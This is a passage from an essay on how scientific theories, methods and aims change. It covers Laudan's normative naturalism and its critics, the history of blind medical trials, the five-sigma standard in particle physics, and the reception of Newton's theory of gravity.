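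| Stage | Theory | Method | Aim | Reason for the latest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1: the weather repeats itself | 1: match this year with similar past years | 1: exact forecasts, months ahead | None yet |
| After step 1 | 2: tiny differences in the air soon grow large | 1 | 1 | In the records, years that began almost alike soon went separate ways |
| After step 2 | 2 | 2: calculate forward from today's measurements, many times, with slightly different starting values | 1 | If theory 2 is right, no past year is similar enough to be a guide |
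| After step 3 | 2 | 2 | 2: reliable odds for the next week or two | The calculated forecasts agree for some days and then scatter |

In the first step, the forecasters follow their old method of looking for pairs of similar years, and what they find counts against their old theory. In the second step, they still want exact forecasts months ahead, but they change their method because the new theory gives them reason to think the old method will never produce such forecasts. They change the aim only in the third step.

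Suppose an error in a temperature forecast doubles every two days. If today's measurement is wrong by 0.1 degrees, the forecast will be wrong by 0.2 degrees after two days, 0.4 after four and 3.2 after ten. Halving the initial error gains forecasters only two days. To gain sixty days, they would have to halve it thirty times, making it about a billion times smaller. They give up aim 1 because they have learned from theory 2 that it is out of reach, which is the kind of criticism that Laudan's first test allows.

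A historian who had letters from only the first and last stages would probably report a Kuhnian revolution. The early and late forecasters disagree about how the weather works, how to study it and what a forecast is for, and each group is wasting its time by the other's standards. But at each step, the people who lived through the change shared two of the three elements and could use them to judge the third.

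The table shows only that a complete change of theory, method and aim can result from a series of smaller changes, each made for a good reason. Historians have to find out from the sources whether real revolutions went through such intermediate stages.

In Laudan's model, the steps can happen in different orders. The forecasters change their aim last, because of what they have discovered. But Sankey notes that, for Laudan, scientists may also adopt a new aim first and then have to develop methods to suit it. The model is therefore compatible with both the view that new aims made great discoveries possible and the view that the discoveries led to new aims.

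### Rules as claims about what works

The forecasters change their method because they come to believe that it doesn't serve their aim. Laudan needed an account of how people can know this. In 1977 he had relied on widely shared intuitions about which episodes in the history of science were reasonable. *Laudan, Intuition and Normative Naturalism* (2020) traces how he later abandoned this approach. He replaced it with what he called normative naturalism, the view that methodological rules are empirical claims about which means achieve which ends.

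Laudan's example is Popper's rule "avoid ad hoc hypotheses". An ad hoc hypothesis is one added to a theory only to save it from a failed prediction. Laudan thought the rule leaves out a condition, and that in full it would be something like "if you want risky theories, avoid ad hoc hypotheses", where a risky theory is one that could easily turn out to be wrong. The full version depends on a claim about the world, that people who avoid ad hoc hypotheses are more likely to end up with risky theories than people who don't. If this claim is false, people who want risky theories have no reason to follow the rule.

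This claim is almost true by definition, since an ad hoc hypothesis protects a theory from being wrong. The approach is more informative with a different aim, such as finding theories that continue to predict correctly. Suppose historians find 100 theories that failed a prediction. In 50 cases, scientists added an ad hoc hypothesis, and 10 of these theories later predicted something new correctly. In the other 50, scientists made a change that they could test independently, and 30 of these theories later predicted something new correctly. These invented success rates of 20 and 60 per cent would support the rule "if you want theories that continue to predict correctly, avoid ad hoc hypotheses", provided that the two groups of theories were otherwise similar.

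But the historians also rely on a rule to draw this conclusion, and someone could ask them to justify that rule too. Laudan answered with a principle that he thought all sides already accepted: if one kind of action has consistently promoted an aim in the past and its rivals have not, people should expect it to do better in future. He argued that if this principle is unsound, no general rule is sound. Sankey notes that a determined sceptic could still ask for a justification of the principle. He thinks Laudan needed only a standard that people already depend on whenever they learn from experience, and that even this standard is open to revision.

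Laudan and his colleagues at Virginia Tech set out to test rules from various philosophers against the history of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics complained that they took the rules out of their historical context. Professional historians also disliked a division of labour in which philosophers would propose the theories and historians would collect the facts.

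Normative naturalism also changes how people judge past scientists. A scientist who wanted infallible knowledge, and had good reason to think a certain method would provide it, acted reasonably in using that method, even if people today have different aims. But Laudan thought that people today should use their own aims to judge whether science has made progress. A scientist may therefore have acted reasonably without contributing anything that anyone now values, or have contributed a great deal through a method that did little for the scientist's own aim.

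Since the rules now depend on the aims, a bad aim can justify a bad rule. Cíntora gives the example of a creationist who wants theories that agree with a literal reading of the Torah. Given this aim, it makes sense to reject modern geology and look for the correct translation. Because these methods serve the aim, Laudan would have to criticise the aim itself, and his criticism would depend on whether his two tests for aims are sound.

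### Should people drop an aim they cannot reach?

The philosopher Harvey Siegel objected that science can show an aim to be unattainable, but not that anyone ought to give it up. Whether to give it up is a value judgement, but Laudan had promised to treat norms as part of empirical knowledge.

Freedman (2006), in *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism*, answers that Siegel confuses two meanings of "natural". A naturalist in Laudan's sense refuses to appeal to anything beyond experience, but may still appeal to values, since people can observe what scientists value. If scientists regularly drop aims because they are unattainable, a naturalist can take the norm against unattainable aims from scientific practice.

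This answers the charge that naturalists may not have norms at all. It answers Siegel's main point less well, because scientists might be wrong to behave as they do. Freedman admits that she derives what people should do from what they actually do, but thinks a naturalist can "just about get away with it" by claiming less for the result.

A more direct reply is that people use aims to choose between methods. If no method brings them closer to an aim, all methods are equally bad, and the aim doesn't help them choose. Anyone who wants guidance therefore has a reason to replace such an aim. The reply still assumes that people want guidance, but Siegel's opponent can reasonably assume that about scientists.

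This second reply covers fewer cases than Laudan wanted. Cíntora distinguishes aims that people can neither reach nor approach from aims they can approach but never reach. For example, no one will ever measure a length without error, but people can reduce the error from a centimetre to a millimetre and then to a thousandth of a millimetre, and at each stage they can use the aim of eliminating error to choose between instruments. Laudan described people who set out to do the impossible as "bizarre, if not pathological". Cíntora replies that this would apply to the Soviet dissidents of the 1950s, who struggled for a political freedom they did not expect to achieve.

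Laudan could say that such people really have a more modest aim, such as a smaller error or a little more freedom. Cíntora answers that nobody can say in advance how much would be enough, so people aim at the ideal itself. If he is right, scientists could have kept certain knowledge as an ideal and tried to get as close to it as possible, even after discovering that it was unattainable.

The test is also difficult to apply in practice, because people often can't tell whether an aim is impossible or only very hard to achieve. Lugg asks whether the lack of any known method is enough to show that an aim is unattainable. In the 1920s, nobody could calculate the next day's weather before the day arrived, but by the mid-1950s forecasters were doing so regularly with electronic computers. Under a strict version of Laudan's test, scientists in the 1920s would have had to abandon this aim. The test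 is much more reliable when a well-supported theory rules the aim out, as with exact forecasts months ahead.

### Can the tests change too?

Laudan wrote as if it were always irrational to pursue an unattainable aim, but Freedman questions whether this test can be permanent. He couldn't say that scientists have always used it, because he denied that they had dropped every abandoned aim for being unattainable. She also doesn't think the test follows from the meaning of "rational", since we don't usually call people irrational for working to end poverty, even if they believe they will never fully succeed. She concludes that the test must be as open to change as everything else in Laudan's model.

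Other communities might then use other tests, such as "pursue only aims with practical uses". If two communities disagree about both their aims and how to criticise aims, they have no neutral way to settle the disagreement. Freedman accepts that this is a form of relativism, but she considers it fairly harmless because people within a community can still tell good reasons from bad ones. They lose only a way to rank communities whose standards conflict.

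Lugg argues that a defender of the hierarchical model could treat Laudan's tests as "metagoals", which people use to judge their ordinary aims. Laudan's model would then still be a hierarchy, with one more level at the top.

In 1994, David Resnik argued that Laudan had repeated some of the mistakes he found in others, and that the model works better if the criteria for assessing aims have no special status. The criteria then become part of the network, and scientists can correct them like any other rule. The history of forecasting suggests how this might happen. After computers made daily calculations possible, people had good reason to replace "drop any aim that you have no method of reaching" with "drop any aim that well-supported theories rule out".

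Resnik's repair makes the model consistent but gives up the fixed test that Freedman thinks Laudan needed to avoid relativism. The table is probably Laudan's best defence. Freedman allows for reasonable change within a tradition and finds a problem only between traditions. But after step 2 the forecasters have a new theory, a new method and the old aim, so it is hard to say which tradition they belong to. If change is gradual, people need only a test that both sides accept at the time, not one that lasts forever. Freedman's problem remains for communities that developed separately, or that moved so far apart that they no longer share a useful test. John Worrall thought the problem was more serious, because without some fixed principles people can call science progressive only by the standards they happen to hold now.

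### When several aims pass

Gerald Doppelt, who defends the stronger reading of Kuhn, raised a different objection to Laudan. Even if both tests are sound and everyone accepts them, several aims may pass, and scientists can't use the tests to choose among them. For example, scientists can achieve both accurate predictions and explanations that unify many phenomena. Both aims are clear enough to use, and each fits many of the theories that scientists accept.

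Some much stranger aims also pass, such as Cíntora's examples "gather data at random" and "seek false theories", which are both easy to achieve. Laudan later excluded most of them by requiring anyone who proposes a new aim for science to be able to keep much of the work that scientists rightly regard as exemplary. Cíntora asks how much they have to keep, and what makes this work exemplary. According to Cíntora, Laudan relied on its success in prediction and control. But prediction and control are aims too, and people who care more about understanding might choose different examples.

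Laudan could accept most of this, since he had claimed only that a reasoned choice between sets of aims is sometimes possible. He also thought that scientists properly want several things at once. In *The Epistemic, the Cognitive, and the Social*, he argues that they want theories of wide scope, and that this differs from wanting true ones. One of his examples is the steady-state theory, according to which the universe has always looked much the same. In his view, the faint background radiation that Bell Labs had discovered didn't refute the theory, but scientists rejected it in the 1960s because it didn't explain the radiation.

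He supports this with a short proof. If a theory T implies a narrower claim C, then C must be true whenever T is, so C is at least as probable:

P(C) ≥ P(T)

"All metals expand when heated" implies "copper expands when heated", so someone who is 90 per cent sure of the first should be at least 90 per cent sure of the second. Scientists prefer the first because it covers more, but they would have no reason to do so if they wanted only claims that are likely to be true. Laudan concludes that wide scope is not a sign of truth and that scientists value it for other reasons. Wanting interesting truths rather than just any truths could also explain this preference, but that would still mean wanting something besides truth.

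The proof makes Doppelt's objection harder to avoid. If scientists want both scope and a high chance of being right, they have to weigh the two against each other, as Anna and Ben did with Kuhn's values, and Laudan's tests provide no way to do this. Two scientists could hold different aims, pass both tests and still disagree without either making a mistake. Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr may have been in this position when they argued about what quantum theory should achieve.

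## Whether some standards must stay fixed: the case of blind trials

Medical testing is a simpler case than the argument between Einstein and Bohr, because doctors largely agreed about their aim. They wanted to know whether a treatment works, but they changed how they tried to find out.

In 1799 the English physician John Haygarth tested Perkins tractors, pointed metal rods that people drew across the skin to relieve pain. He first tried wooden imitations, painted to look like metal, on five patients with chronic rheumatism at a hospital in Bath. Four said they felt better. The next day he used the metal rods on the same patients, with much the same result. He concluded that the patients' expectations had relieved the pain, a response doctors now call the placebo effect.

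The placebo effect spoils the most obvious test, which is to compare patients who get a treatment with patients who get nothing. Suppose 60 out of 100 people recover with a pill and 40 out of 100 without it. The pill may have cured the extra 20, or their belief in it may have. To find out, researchers can give the second group a dummy pill and keep all the patients from knowing which pill they have taken. If 58 people now recover on the dummy, the real pill has done very little. (These figures are invented.)

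Researchers' expectations can affect results too. In a Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis, two neurologists examined each of the 168 patients, one who knew which treatment the patient was getting and one who didn't. The investigators reported in 1994 that the neurologists who knew had found a benefit from one treatment, plasma exchange, after six, twelve and twenty-four months, while those who didn't know had found none. Double-blind trials guard against both problems, because neither the patients nor the researchers who treat and assess them know who is getting which treatment.

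Doctors were slow to adopt double-blind trials, which became normal for new drugs only in the 1950s and 1960s. Critics of homeopathy in Nuremberg had already run one in 1835. They handed out vials of either a homeopathic salt solution or plain water, and neither the volunteers nor the people distributing the vials knew which was which. Of the 50 volunteers who reported back, 8 had noticed something unusual, 5 after the solution and 3 after the water. In 1955 the American anaesthetist Henry Beecher pooled 15 studies with 1,082 patients and estimated that about 35 per cent got satisfactory relief from a placebo.

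Doctors had adopted a new rule for an old aim because of what they had learned about patients and researchers. This is how rules should change according to Laudan's normative naturalism, which treats them as claims about what works. But someone who believes in permanent standards can say that the doctors were applying an old principle to new facts.

### Worrall against Laudan

In 1988 John Worrall reviewed *Science and Values* and argued that Laudan's model leads to relativism. Sankey follows the dispute through Laudan's reply and Worrall's answer, both published in 1989. Worrall defended a core of principles for judging theories that stays fixed throughout the history of science. In his view, "laying down fixed principles of scientific theory-appraisal is the only alternative to relativism".

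A physician in 1750 might judge remedies by asking the most experienced healers, while a researcher today judges them by double-blind trials. The researcher thinks medicine has advanced because modern drugs pass such trials, but the physician could answer that it has declined because nobody asks the healers any more. If no principle applies to both, each is right by their own rule, and neither can claim to be right in any further sense.

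Worrall also saw a practical danger in denying all fixed standards. Defenders of a discredited method can admit that scientists reject it today but reply that standards change and that scientists may soon adopt theirs. He thought that someone who denies fixed standards can give them no good reason to abandon the method now.

Laudan replied that a method isn't justified by having stayed the same. People might have used the same method since the beginning of science and been wrong to use it, so a relativist could still ask what makes it a good method. He called the claim that scientists have always worked the same way a "laughably feeble response to the relativist's demand". To answer the relativist, he argued, we need evidence that one method works better than another, and such evidence is just as good if scientists adopted the method last year. He also thought Worrall had exaggerated his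 position. Laudan had claimed that scientists have abandoned or changed some central rules and that no rule is immune to change in principle, not that everything has changed.

Worrall answered that justification has to stop somewhere. Anyone who offers evidence for a method relies on some principle about evidence, and a sceptic can ask for a justification of that principle too. In the end, he wrote, people must stop arguing and assert certain basic principles of rationality "dogmatically". If Laudan wanted to call this relativism, "relativism wins". But Worrall thought the more serious threat came from people who say no standards are fixed.

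Worrall and Laudan were partly answering different questions. Worrall asked how anyone could compare the science of different periods, and Laudan asked what makes any method worth using. Sankey sides with Laudan on both questions. A rule can have better evidence behind it than its rivals, so people can have a reason to prefer it even if no rule is permanent. They can then judge past science by their own aims, as Laudan recommended.

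On Sankey's account, the researcher could tell the physician of 1750 that healers often endorsed remedies that did nothing, and that blind trials exposed those remedies. The physician would then have a reason to change his method, provided he too wanted to know which remedies work. But he could ask why he should trust this evidence. The researcher could give further evidence and face the same question again, argue in a circle, or stop at an undefended claim. Sankey calls this regress a serious threat, and Laudan's principle about learning from past results does not remove it.

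Sankey thinks a naturalist can tolerate the regress. Scientists never justify their methods in a way that would satisfy a complete sceptic, and he sees no reason for philosophers to ask more of them.

This is reasonable, but it means that Laudan offers no further defence of his principle, much as Worrall predicted. Sankey considers even that principle open to revision, but it is hard to imagine how anyone would revise it. People who concluded from a series of disappointments that past results are no guide to the future would be using past results as a guide. In practice, then, Laudan has at least one fixed principle, although it is too general to determine how a drug should be tested.

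### A new rule or an old principle?

Worrall's supporters could say that doctors followed one principle all along, "rule out rival causes", and only learned of more causes to rule out. Before 1799 they knew about some, such as diet and natural recovery. Haygarth then identified patients' expectations as another, and later researchers added their own expectations.

Abímbólá (2006), in *Rationality and Methodological Change*, gives a general version of this argument. He distinguishes broad methodology, whose rules depend on theories about the world, from narrow methodology, whose rules do not. "Explain light mechanically" is a broad rule, and physicists dropped it when they dropped the theories behind it. One of his narrow rules is that a new theory must eventually explain all the empirical successes of its rival. He argues that scientists change their broad rules to satisfy the narrow ones.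 Blinding would be a broad rule, since it depends on claims about human psychology.

Abímbólá's narrow rule is not obviously permanent. The phlogiston chemists' explanation of why metals are alike had no replacement for more than a century. The word "eventually" lets the rule survive this case, because later chemists did explain the resemblance, but people in the meantime could hardly have used the rule to choose between the theories. Abímbólá could also deny that the phlogiston explanation was an empirical success, but then someone would have to say what counts as one.

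To find out whether "rule out rival causes" really guided doctors, historians could ask, among other things, what testers did about rival causes before anyone worried about placebos. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind chose twelve sailors with scurvy whose cases were as similar as possible. He divided them into six pairs, gave each pair a different remedy, and kept all the men in one place on the same basic diet. Lind did nothing about the sailors' expectations, but he controlled the other differences he thought might matter.

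The arguments of the new test's opponents are also evidence of whether they shared the principle behind it. If they did, they should have disputed the facts while accepting that the facts mattered. Defenders of Perkins tractors did something like this when they answered that the rods had cured infants and horses, which presumably had no beliefs about them. They were trying to rule out imagination as a cause. An opponent who admitted that imagination could explain the cures but saw no need to rule it out would have rejected the principle.

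Historians could also look at when researchers leave blinding out. In its 1948 trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis, the British Medical Research Council gave 55 patients the drug and bed rest, and 52 bed rest alone. The second group got no dummy injections, so patients could tell what they were getting. But the specialists who judged the X-rays didn't know which patients had taken the drug. Within six months, 4 patients in the first group and 14 in the second had died. The investigators blinded the people whose expectations could most easily affect the results, and they counted deaths, which don't depend on anyone's opinion. This makes sense if they wanted to rule out plausible rival causes and treated blinding as one way to do it.

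For these tests, the old principle explains more than the new rule does, including some of the exceptions. It is less clear that the principle goes back to the beginning of medicine. A doctor who trusts the judgement of experienced healers doesn't compare patients. Between Haygarth and the 1950s, many doctors knew that a patient's belief could relieve pain but still relied on their own impressions of a drug. They may have thought the effect too small to matter, which is compatible with the principle, or they may have had no such principle. Letters and reviews in which they explained why they saw no need for a blind comparison could help settle this.

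Worrall's supporters would also have to say in advance what would count against their view that the principle of ruling out rival causes is permanent. If the principle only requires a community to rule out the causes it happens to worry about, then every community follows it, even one that worries about none, and the principle would be permanent because it forbids nothing.

Even if the principle is old, Laudan can ask what justifies blinding in particular, and the evidence for blinding is more mixed than its reputation suggests. The Canadian neurologists are strong evidence for it, because they differed over the same patients. But in 2020 Moustgaard and colleagues compared blinded with unblinded trials across 142 meta-analyses and found no average difference in the measured effects of treatments. Blinding may matter less than researchers assumed, or the trials may be too different to compare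 well. Estimates of the placebo effect have also shrunk since Beecher, who had no untreated patients for comparison and so counted people who would have recovered anyway. In 2001 Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche pooled 114 trials that did include untreated patients. They found possible small effects on pain and other outcomes that patients report themselves, and little effect on other outcomes.

Researchers still blind their trials, which is sensible if the aim is to exclude a cause that might matter in the trial at hand, even if it matters little on average. But if better studies confirmed that blinding makes no difference to some kinds of trials, such as those that count deaths, researchers would have a reason to stop blinding them. Worrall could accept this, since the principle would not have changed. It would also clearly fit Laudan's account, because evidence would have corrected a rule.

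### Deriving the double-blind rule

Hakob Barseghyan, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, has proposed general laws for how theories and methods change. The textbook chapter *The Laws of Scientific Change* presents four of them. A community's "method" is what it expects of a new theory before accepting it, whether or not anyone has written this down. According to the law of method employment, a community starts to use a method only when that method follows deductively from theories it accepts and methods it already uses.

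The chapter follows an invented sleeping pill and its successors through several trials. With its unstated assumption written out, the derivation goes as follows:

1. Researchers already expect a trial to separate the effects of a drug from any other influence they know about.
2. They learn that exercise, diet and stress also affect sleep. It follows that they need a second group of patients who live under similar conditions but don't take the drug.
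3. They learn that patients may sleep better because they believe they have taken a drug. Both groups must therefore get pills, and the patients must not know which pills are real.
4. They learn that researchers who know can give this away through unintended cues. So the researchers who hand out the pills must not know either.

Each new theory adds a requirement, and together the requirements amount to a double-blind trial. The expectation in the first step stays the same as the method changes, and it is very close to "rule out rival causes". The chapter argues that every method that assumes at least one empirical theory can change, because such theories can change. This leaves open whether some methods assume no empirical theory. If the expectation in the first step is such a method, Barseghyan's law is compatible with Worrall's fixed core.

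The fourth step implies only that researchers' cues must not affect the result, so it doesn't strictly require a double-blind trial. Researchers could also have a machine dispense the pills, or measure something that cues can't influence. The accepted theories determine what a trial has to achieve, but people still have to invent a way to achieve it and decide whether it is worth the money and effort.

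The law also allows a community to adopt a method only once the method follows from what the community accepts, and it can't be used to predict when adoption will happen. The Nuremberg experimenters used the whole procedure in 1835, but it took more than a century to become normal. Barseghyan could say that the medical community had not yet accepted the relevant theories. Historians would then need evidence of what doctors accepted that doesn't depend on which methods they used, because otherwise no case could count against the law.

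The law describes how methods change, but it doesn't imply that the changes are improvements. The chapter also applies it to medieval scholars, who believed that every thing has a nature and that an experienced person can grasp this nature intuitively. It follows from these beliefs that they should accept what experienced people find evident, so the right person to ask about bees is an experienced beekeeper. This derivation fits the law as well as the one for blind trials does. Deciding whether medicine has made progress therefore requires a further argument, such as Laudan's appeal to which methods have worked.

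The chapter acknowledges that researchers in a small field called scientonomy accept these laws, but historians and philosophers of science in general do not. More of them doubt than believe that a general theory of scientific change is possible.

### Learning how to learn

The American philosopher Dudley Shapere also held that scientists derive their methods from what they know, but he wanted to explain why this is reasonable. In his view, as scientists learn about the world, they also learn how to learn about it. What they learn can change any part of science, including what counts as an observation.

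Shapere's main example, which Abímbólá examines in detail, is an experiment to observe the centre of the Sun. Light from the core collides with so much gas on its way out that it takes between 100,000 and a million years to reach the surface, and the collisions change it drastically. Neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything, come straight out. Physicists placed a tank of 400,000 litres of cleaning fluid 4,850 feet underground, where a few neutrinos would turn chlorine atoms in the fluid into argon, and counted the argon atoms. They called this direct observation of the Sun's core. Shapere thought this was justified because they had well-supported theories of how neutrinos form, travel and react with chlorine. He regarded the human eye as one kind of detector among many.

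Shapere thought that an accepted belief may shape a method only if it has been successful, is relevant to the subject, and nobody has a specific and compelling reason to doubt it. The general worry that any belief might be wrong doesn't count. In medicine, people could always say that something might be wrong with comparing treated and untreated patients, but Haygarth identified a particular flaw and showed how to test for it. Shapere thought that a series of such reasoned steps can connect standards that look completely different, and that change is rational when it does.

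The Sun experiment later showed how such doubts arise. The tank registered only about a third of the expected neutrinos, which gave physicists a specific reason to doubt either their theory of the Sun or their theory of neutrinos. Around 2001, other experiments showed that neutrinos come in several types and change from one to another on the way to Earth. The tank could detect only one type. Physicists had based their method partly on the false belief that neutrinos do not change type, and they discovered the error by using the method.

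Abímbólá objects that Shapere keeps a fixed core. In Shapere's account, scientists may change any particular rule, but only through a chain of reasons, and only on the basis of beliefs that are successful, relevant and free from specific doubt. If Shapere let these conditions change too, Abímbólá argues, he would fall back into the relativism he wanted to avoid. Laudan has the same difficulty with his principle of learning from experience. Both deny that any rule for judging theories is permanent, but rely on something permanent to explain how to change the rules.

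This partly supports Worrall. Scientists seem to need some constant way of telling better rules from worse ones, or they could not say they had learned anything. But the principles that remain are very general, and no one could work out from them how to run a trial without also knowing facts about placebos and neurologists.

### Five sigma

Particle physicists have also tightened a rule after bad experiences, in their case a numerical threshold of five sigma. Sigma is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance variation. If physicists expect about 100 events from known processes, chance will typically move the count up or down by about 10, so they would need roughly 150 events for five sigma. In 2012 two groups at the Large Hadron Collider announced a new particle that looked like the long-predicted Higgs boson, and both reported a five-sigma effect.

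Lyons (2023) explains in *Five sigma revisited* that if nothing new is there, chance will produce an excess of that size no more than about 3 times in 10 million, which is about as likely as calling 22 coin tosses in a row correctly. This figure is not the probability that the discovery is false. Lyons illustrates the difference with an invented example. Even if 60 per cent of murderers eat toast for breakfast, someone who eats toast is not therefore 60 per cent likely to be a murderer.

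So strict a rule makes sense because physicists look in so many places. In the 1960s they searched for new particles by looking for bumps in graphs. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) quotes a 1968 estimate by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld that the field was producing "at least 100,000 potential bumps per year". If each is an independent chance of a false alarm, the expected numbers are:

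| Threshold | Probability of an excess this large by chance | False alarms among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 1 in 740 | 135 |
| 4 sigma | 1 in 32,000 | 3 |
| 5 sigma | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.03 |

With a three-sigma threshold, physicists would announce a non-existent particle every few days, compared with about once in 35 years at five sigma. Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly five sigma, according to *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013).

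His colleagues took decades to follow this advice. In *Shifting Standards*, the physicist and historian Allan Franklin traces how they went from having no standard in the early 1960s to requiring three sigma, then four and finally five. *On the Five Sigma Standard in Particle Physics* (Staley 2013) draws on Franklin's work. In 1961 the discoverers of the eta particle calculated no probability. They reported how many events they expected and how many they saw, with a graph that showed a clear peak. A particle physicist writing on Science 2.0 recalls that nobody applied a five-sigma rule to the W and Z bosons, which won their discoverers the 1984 Nobel Prize.

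Five sigma became established as a standard during the search for the top quark in the mid-1990s. One group at Fermilab, near Chicago, had a 2.8-sigma effect and deliberately claimed only "evidence" for the particle. With more data, that group and a second one reached five sigma and claimed "observation". This distinction became firmer over the next twenty years in the two leading journals that Franklin examined.

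Staley reports that physicists often justify the rule by pointing to three-sigma discoveries that turned out to be wrong. In a more recent case, both groups at the Large Hadron Collider saw an excess at an energy of 750 GeV in 2015, which *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) puts at 3.9 sigma for one group and 3.4 for the other. It disappeared when they collected more data. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) notes that after a false discovery, physicists tend to think the threshold should be higher.

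A higher threshold protects against chance but not against mistakes in the equipment or the analysis. In 2004 a group in Hamburg announced a particle made of five quarks at 6.2 sigma, and physicists later judged this to be an error. Franklin found a mistaken result at 20 sigma. Lyons points out that if researchers underestimate their uncertainty by half, an ordinary three-sigma variation looks like a six-sigma one.

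Physicists borrowed blinding from medicine to deal with such errors. In 1979 one team claimed to have found free quarks because several small levitated spheres appeared to carry a third of a unit of charge. The raw measurements needed large corrections, and the physicist Luis Alvarez suggested that the team make them without seeing how each one affected the answer. The team published nothing more on the subject.

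The five-sigma threshold does not follow from this in the way that Barseghyan's law would require. Physicists could conclude from the number of searches and the record of false signals that three sigma was too low, but not that five was right. Lyons thinks it is unreasonable to call a 5.1 sigma result a discovery but not a 4.9 sigma one. He would prefer physicists to judge each claim by considering how surprising it is, how many places they searched and how well they understand their errors.

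Physicists also don't require five sigma to rule a particle out. According to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020), they accept up to a 5 per cent risk of wrongly excluding a real particle, because they find this much less embarrassing than announcing one that doesn't exist. They learned from experience how often each mistake happens, but they also had to decide how much worse a false discovery is than a false exclusion.

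## Gravity, hidden causes and the demand for a mechanism

Newton's critics mostly agreed that his law of gravity fitted the motions of the planets, but objected that he had not explained what makes bodies attract one another. By the middle of the eighteenth century, leading physicists relied on the law without that explanation. Yet many of their contemporaries were explaining heat, electricity and thought by invisible fluids, which Newton's stated method seemed to forbid. Laudan believed that this conflict between theories and method changed the standards of science.

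### The closed clock

From Aristotle onwards, philosophers reserved the word "science" for knowledge they could demonstrate. A demonstration starts from principles that are certain and deduces the effect from them, as in geometry. People who study nature usually have to work in the other direction, from an effect they can see to a cause they can't, and different causes can produce the same effect. *The Method of Hypotheses in Early Modern Natural Philosophy* (Fatollahi, 2026) gives an example that was popular at the time. Someone who sees only the outside of a clock can't tell whether weights or a spring drive it.

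McMullin, in *The Impact of Newton's Principia on the Philosophy of Science*, traces how seventeenth-century investigators learned to accept less than demonstration. Galileo still wanted demonstration. He explained the tides by the Earth's motions and tended to assume that no other explanation was possible, because then the tides would come close to proving Copernicus right. The chemist Robert Boyle was content with the best explanation he could find. He held that the weight of the air supports the mercury in a barometer, and when he pumped air away from the open mercury, the column dropped, which his rivals could hardly explain. Huygens wrote in his *Treatise on Light* (1690) that such reasoning gives only probability, though often very nearly a complete proof.

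Aristotle had required a demonstration to start from what is essential to a thing, and mechanical philosophers kept part of this ideal. If matter is essentially whatever takes up space, then size, shape and motion follow from what matter is, and an explanation that uses nothing else leaves no mystery in the bodies themselves. Descartes explained magnets in this way, by streams of tiny grooved particles. He ruled out the possibility that a magnet contains something like a soul, on the grounds that nobody can form a clear idea of such a thing. A mechanical philosopher could therefore be sure that particles caused an effect without being sure which ones.

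### What Huygens and Leibniz found missing

Descartes had also explained the orbits of the planets by vortices of fine matter that carry them around the Sun. Newton replaced the vortices with a force between bodies that may be millions of miles apart. Huygens thought that people must conceive the causes of all natural effects mechanically or "give up all hope of ever understanding anything in physics". He explained weight by a fine, imperceptible matter and did not claim to be certain of this explanation. But he wrote that if his main hypothesis was false, there was little hope of finding the true one within sound philosophy. Fatollahi points out that Huygens's confidence depended on the lack of an acceptable rival.

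Leibniz was more conciliatory at first. In 1693 he praised Newton for discovering that an attraction towards the Sun can produce the elliptical orbits Kepler had found, but he insisted that a moving fluid must be the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophy* describes how his position hardened. In a letter he published in 1712, he said he had no objection if the Newtonians meant that gravity has a mechanism nobody has found yet. If they meant that it has no mechanism, he argued, they were appealing to an occult quality, a hidden power that nobody can explain and that not even God could make intelligible. This was a serious insult, because followers of Descartes had criticized the Aristotelians for appealing to such powers.

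Leibniz could therefore accept an unfinished explanation, but he objected to the suggestion, made by some Newtonians, that there was nothing further to find. For example, Roger Cotes, who edited the second edition of the *Principia*, wrote in its preface that gravity is a basic quality of all bodies, like being extended in space.

### Mechanics but not physics

In August 1688 an anonymous reviewer in the *Journal des sçavans*, a learned journal in Paris, praised Newton's *Principia* as the most perfect mechanics but denied that it was physics. The reviewer used "mechanics" to mean mathematical deductions about how bodies would move under certain assumptions, whereas physics had to describe how they really move. The reviewer thought that most of Newton's assumptions were arbitrary and that Newton would have a physics only when he replaced the motions he had supposed with the true ones.

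Fatollahi explains this verdict partly as a misunderstanding. Astronomers had long used the word "hypothesis" for a device that gives the right positions of the planets but need not be true. The theologian Andreas Osiander presented the moving Earth this way in his preface to Copernicus's book. Newton began the third part of his first edition with nine propositions labelled "hypotheses", and the reviewer took them for devices of this kind. But Newton meant the starting points of an argument, as geometers did, and he thought experience supported them. In later editions he renamed most of them "rules" or "phenomena".

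The new labels dealt with the charge that Newton had made up his premises, but they did not satisfy Huygens or Leibniz, who could accept every premise about the observed motions and still ask why bodies attract. According to McMullin, such critics thought the *Principia* might be useful for prediction, as Ptolemy's circles had been, but was not a proper account of nature.

### What Newton offered instead

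Newton claimed to derive his law of gravity from phenomena, meaning regularities in what people observe. *The Reception of Newton's Principia* (Nauenberg, 2015) describes one of Newton's arguments, the Moon test. In modern figures, a stone near the ground falls about 4.9 metres in the first second. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as the stone is. If the Earth's pull weakens with the square of the distance, it should be 60 × 60 = 3,600 times weaker at the Moon. The distance a body falls also grows with the square of the time, so the Moon should take a minute to fall as far as the stone falls in a second.

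The Moon falls in the sense that its path bends away from a straight line towards the Earth. For a circular orbit of radius r and period T, the fall in a short time t is:

d = ½ × (4π²r / T²) × t²

With r = 384 million metres, T = 2.36 million seconds and t = 60 seconds, d is about 4.9 metres. Newton concluded that the force holding the Moon in its orbit is ordinary weight.

Nauenberg thinks Newton had an even better argument for the inverse-square law. The long axis of each planet's orbit hardly turns over the centuries, and Newton proved that it would turn if the force followed a slightly different law. If the force weakened as the distance to the power 2.001 instead of 2, the axis of the Earth's orbit would turn by about 0.18 degrees a year, or half a circle in 1,000 years, and astronomers would have noticed.

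Newton could make both arguments without knowing what gravity is, because he treated force as a quantity measurable by its effect on motion. McMullin distinguishes two meanings of "the Sun attracts the Earth". It can mean that the Sun does something to the Earth, or only that the Earth tends to accelerate towards the Sun by a certain amount at a certain distance. Newton's calculations needed only the second meaning.

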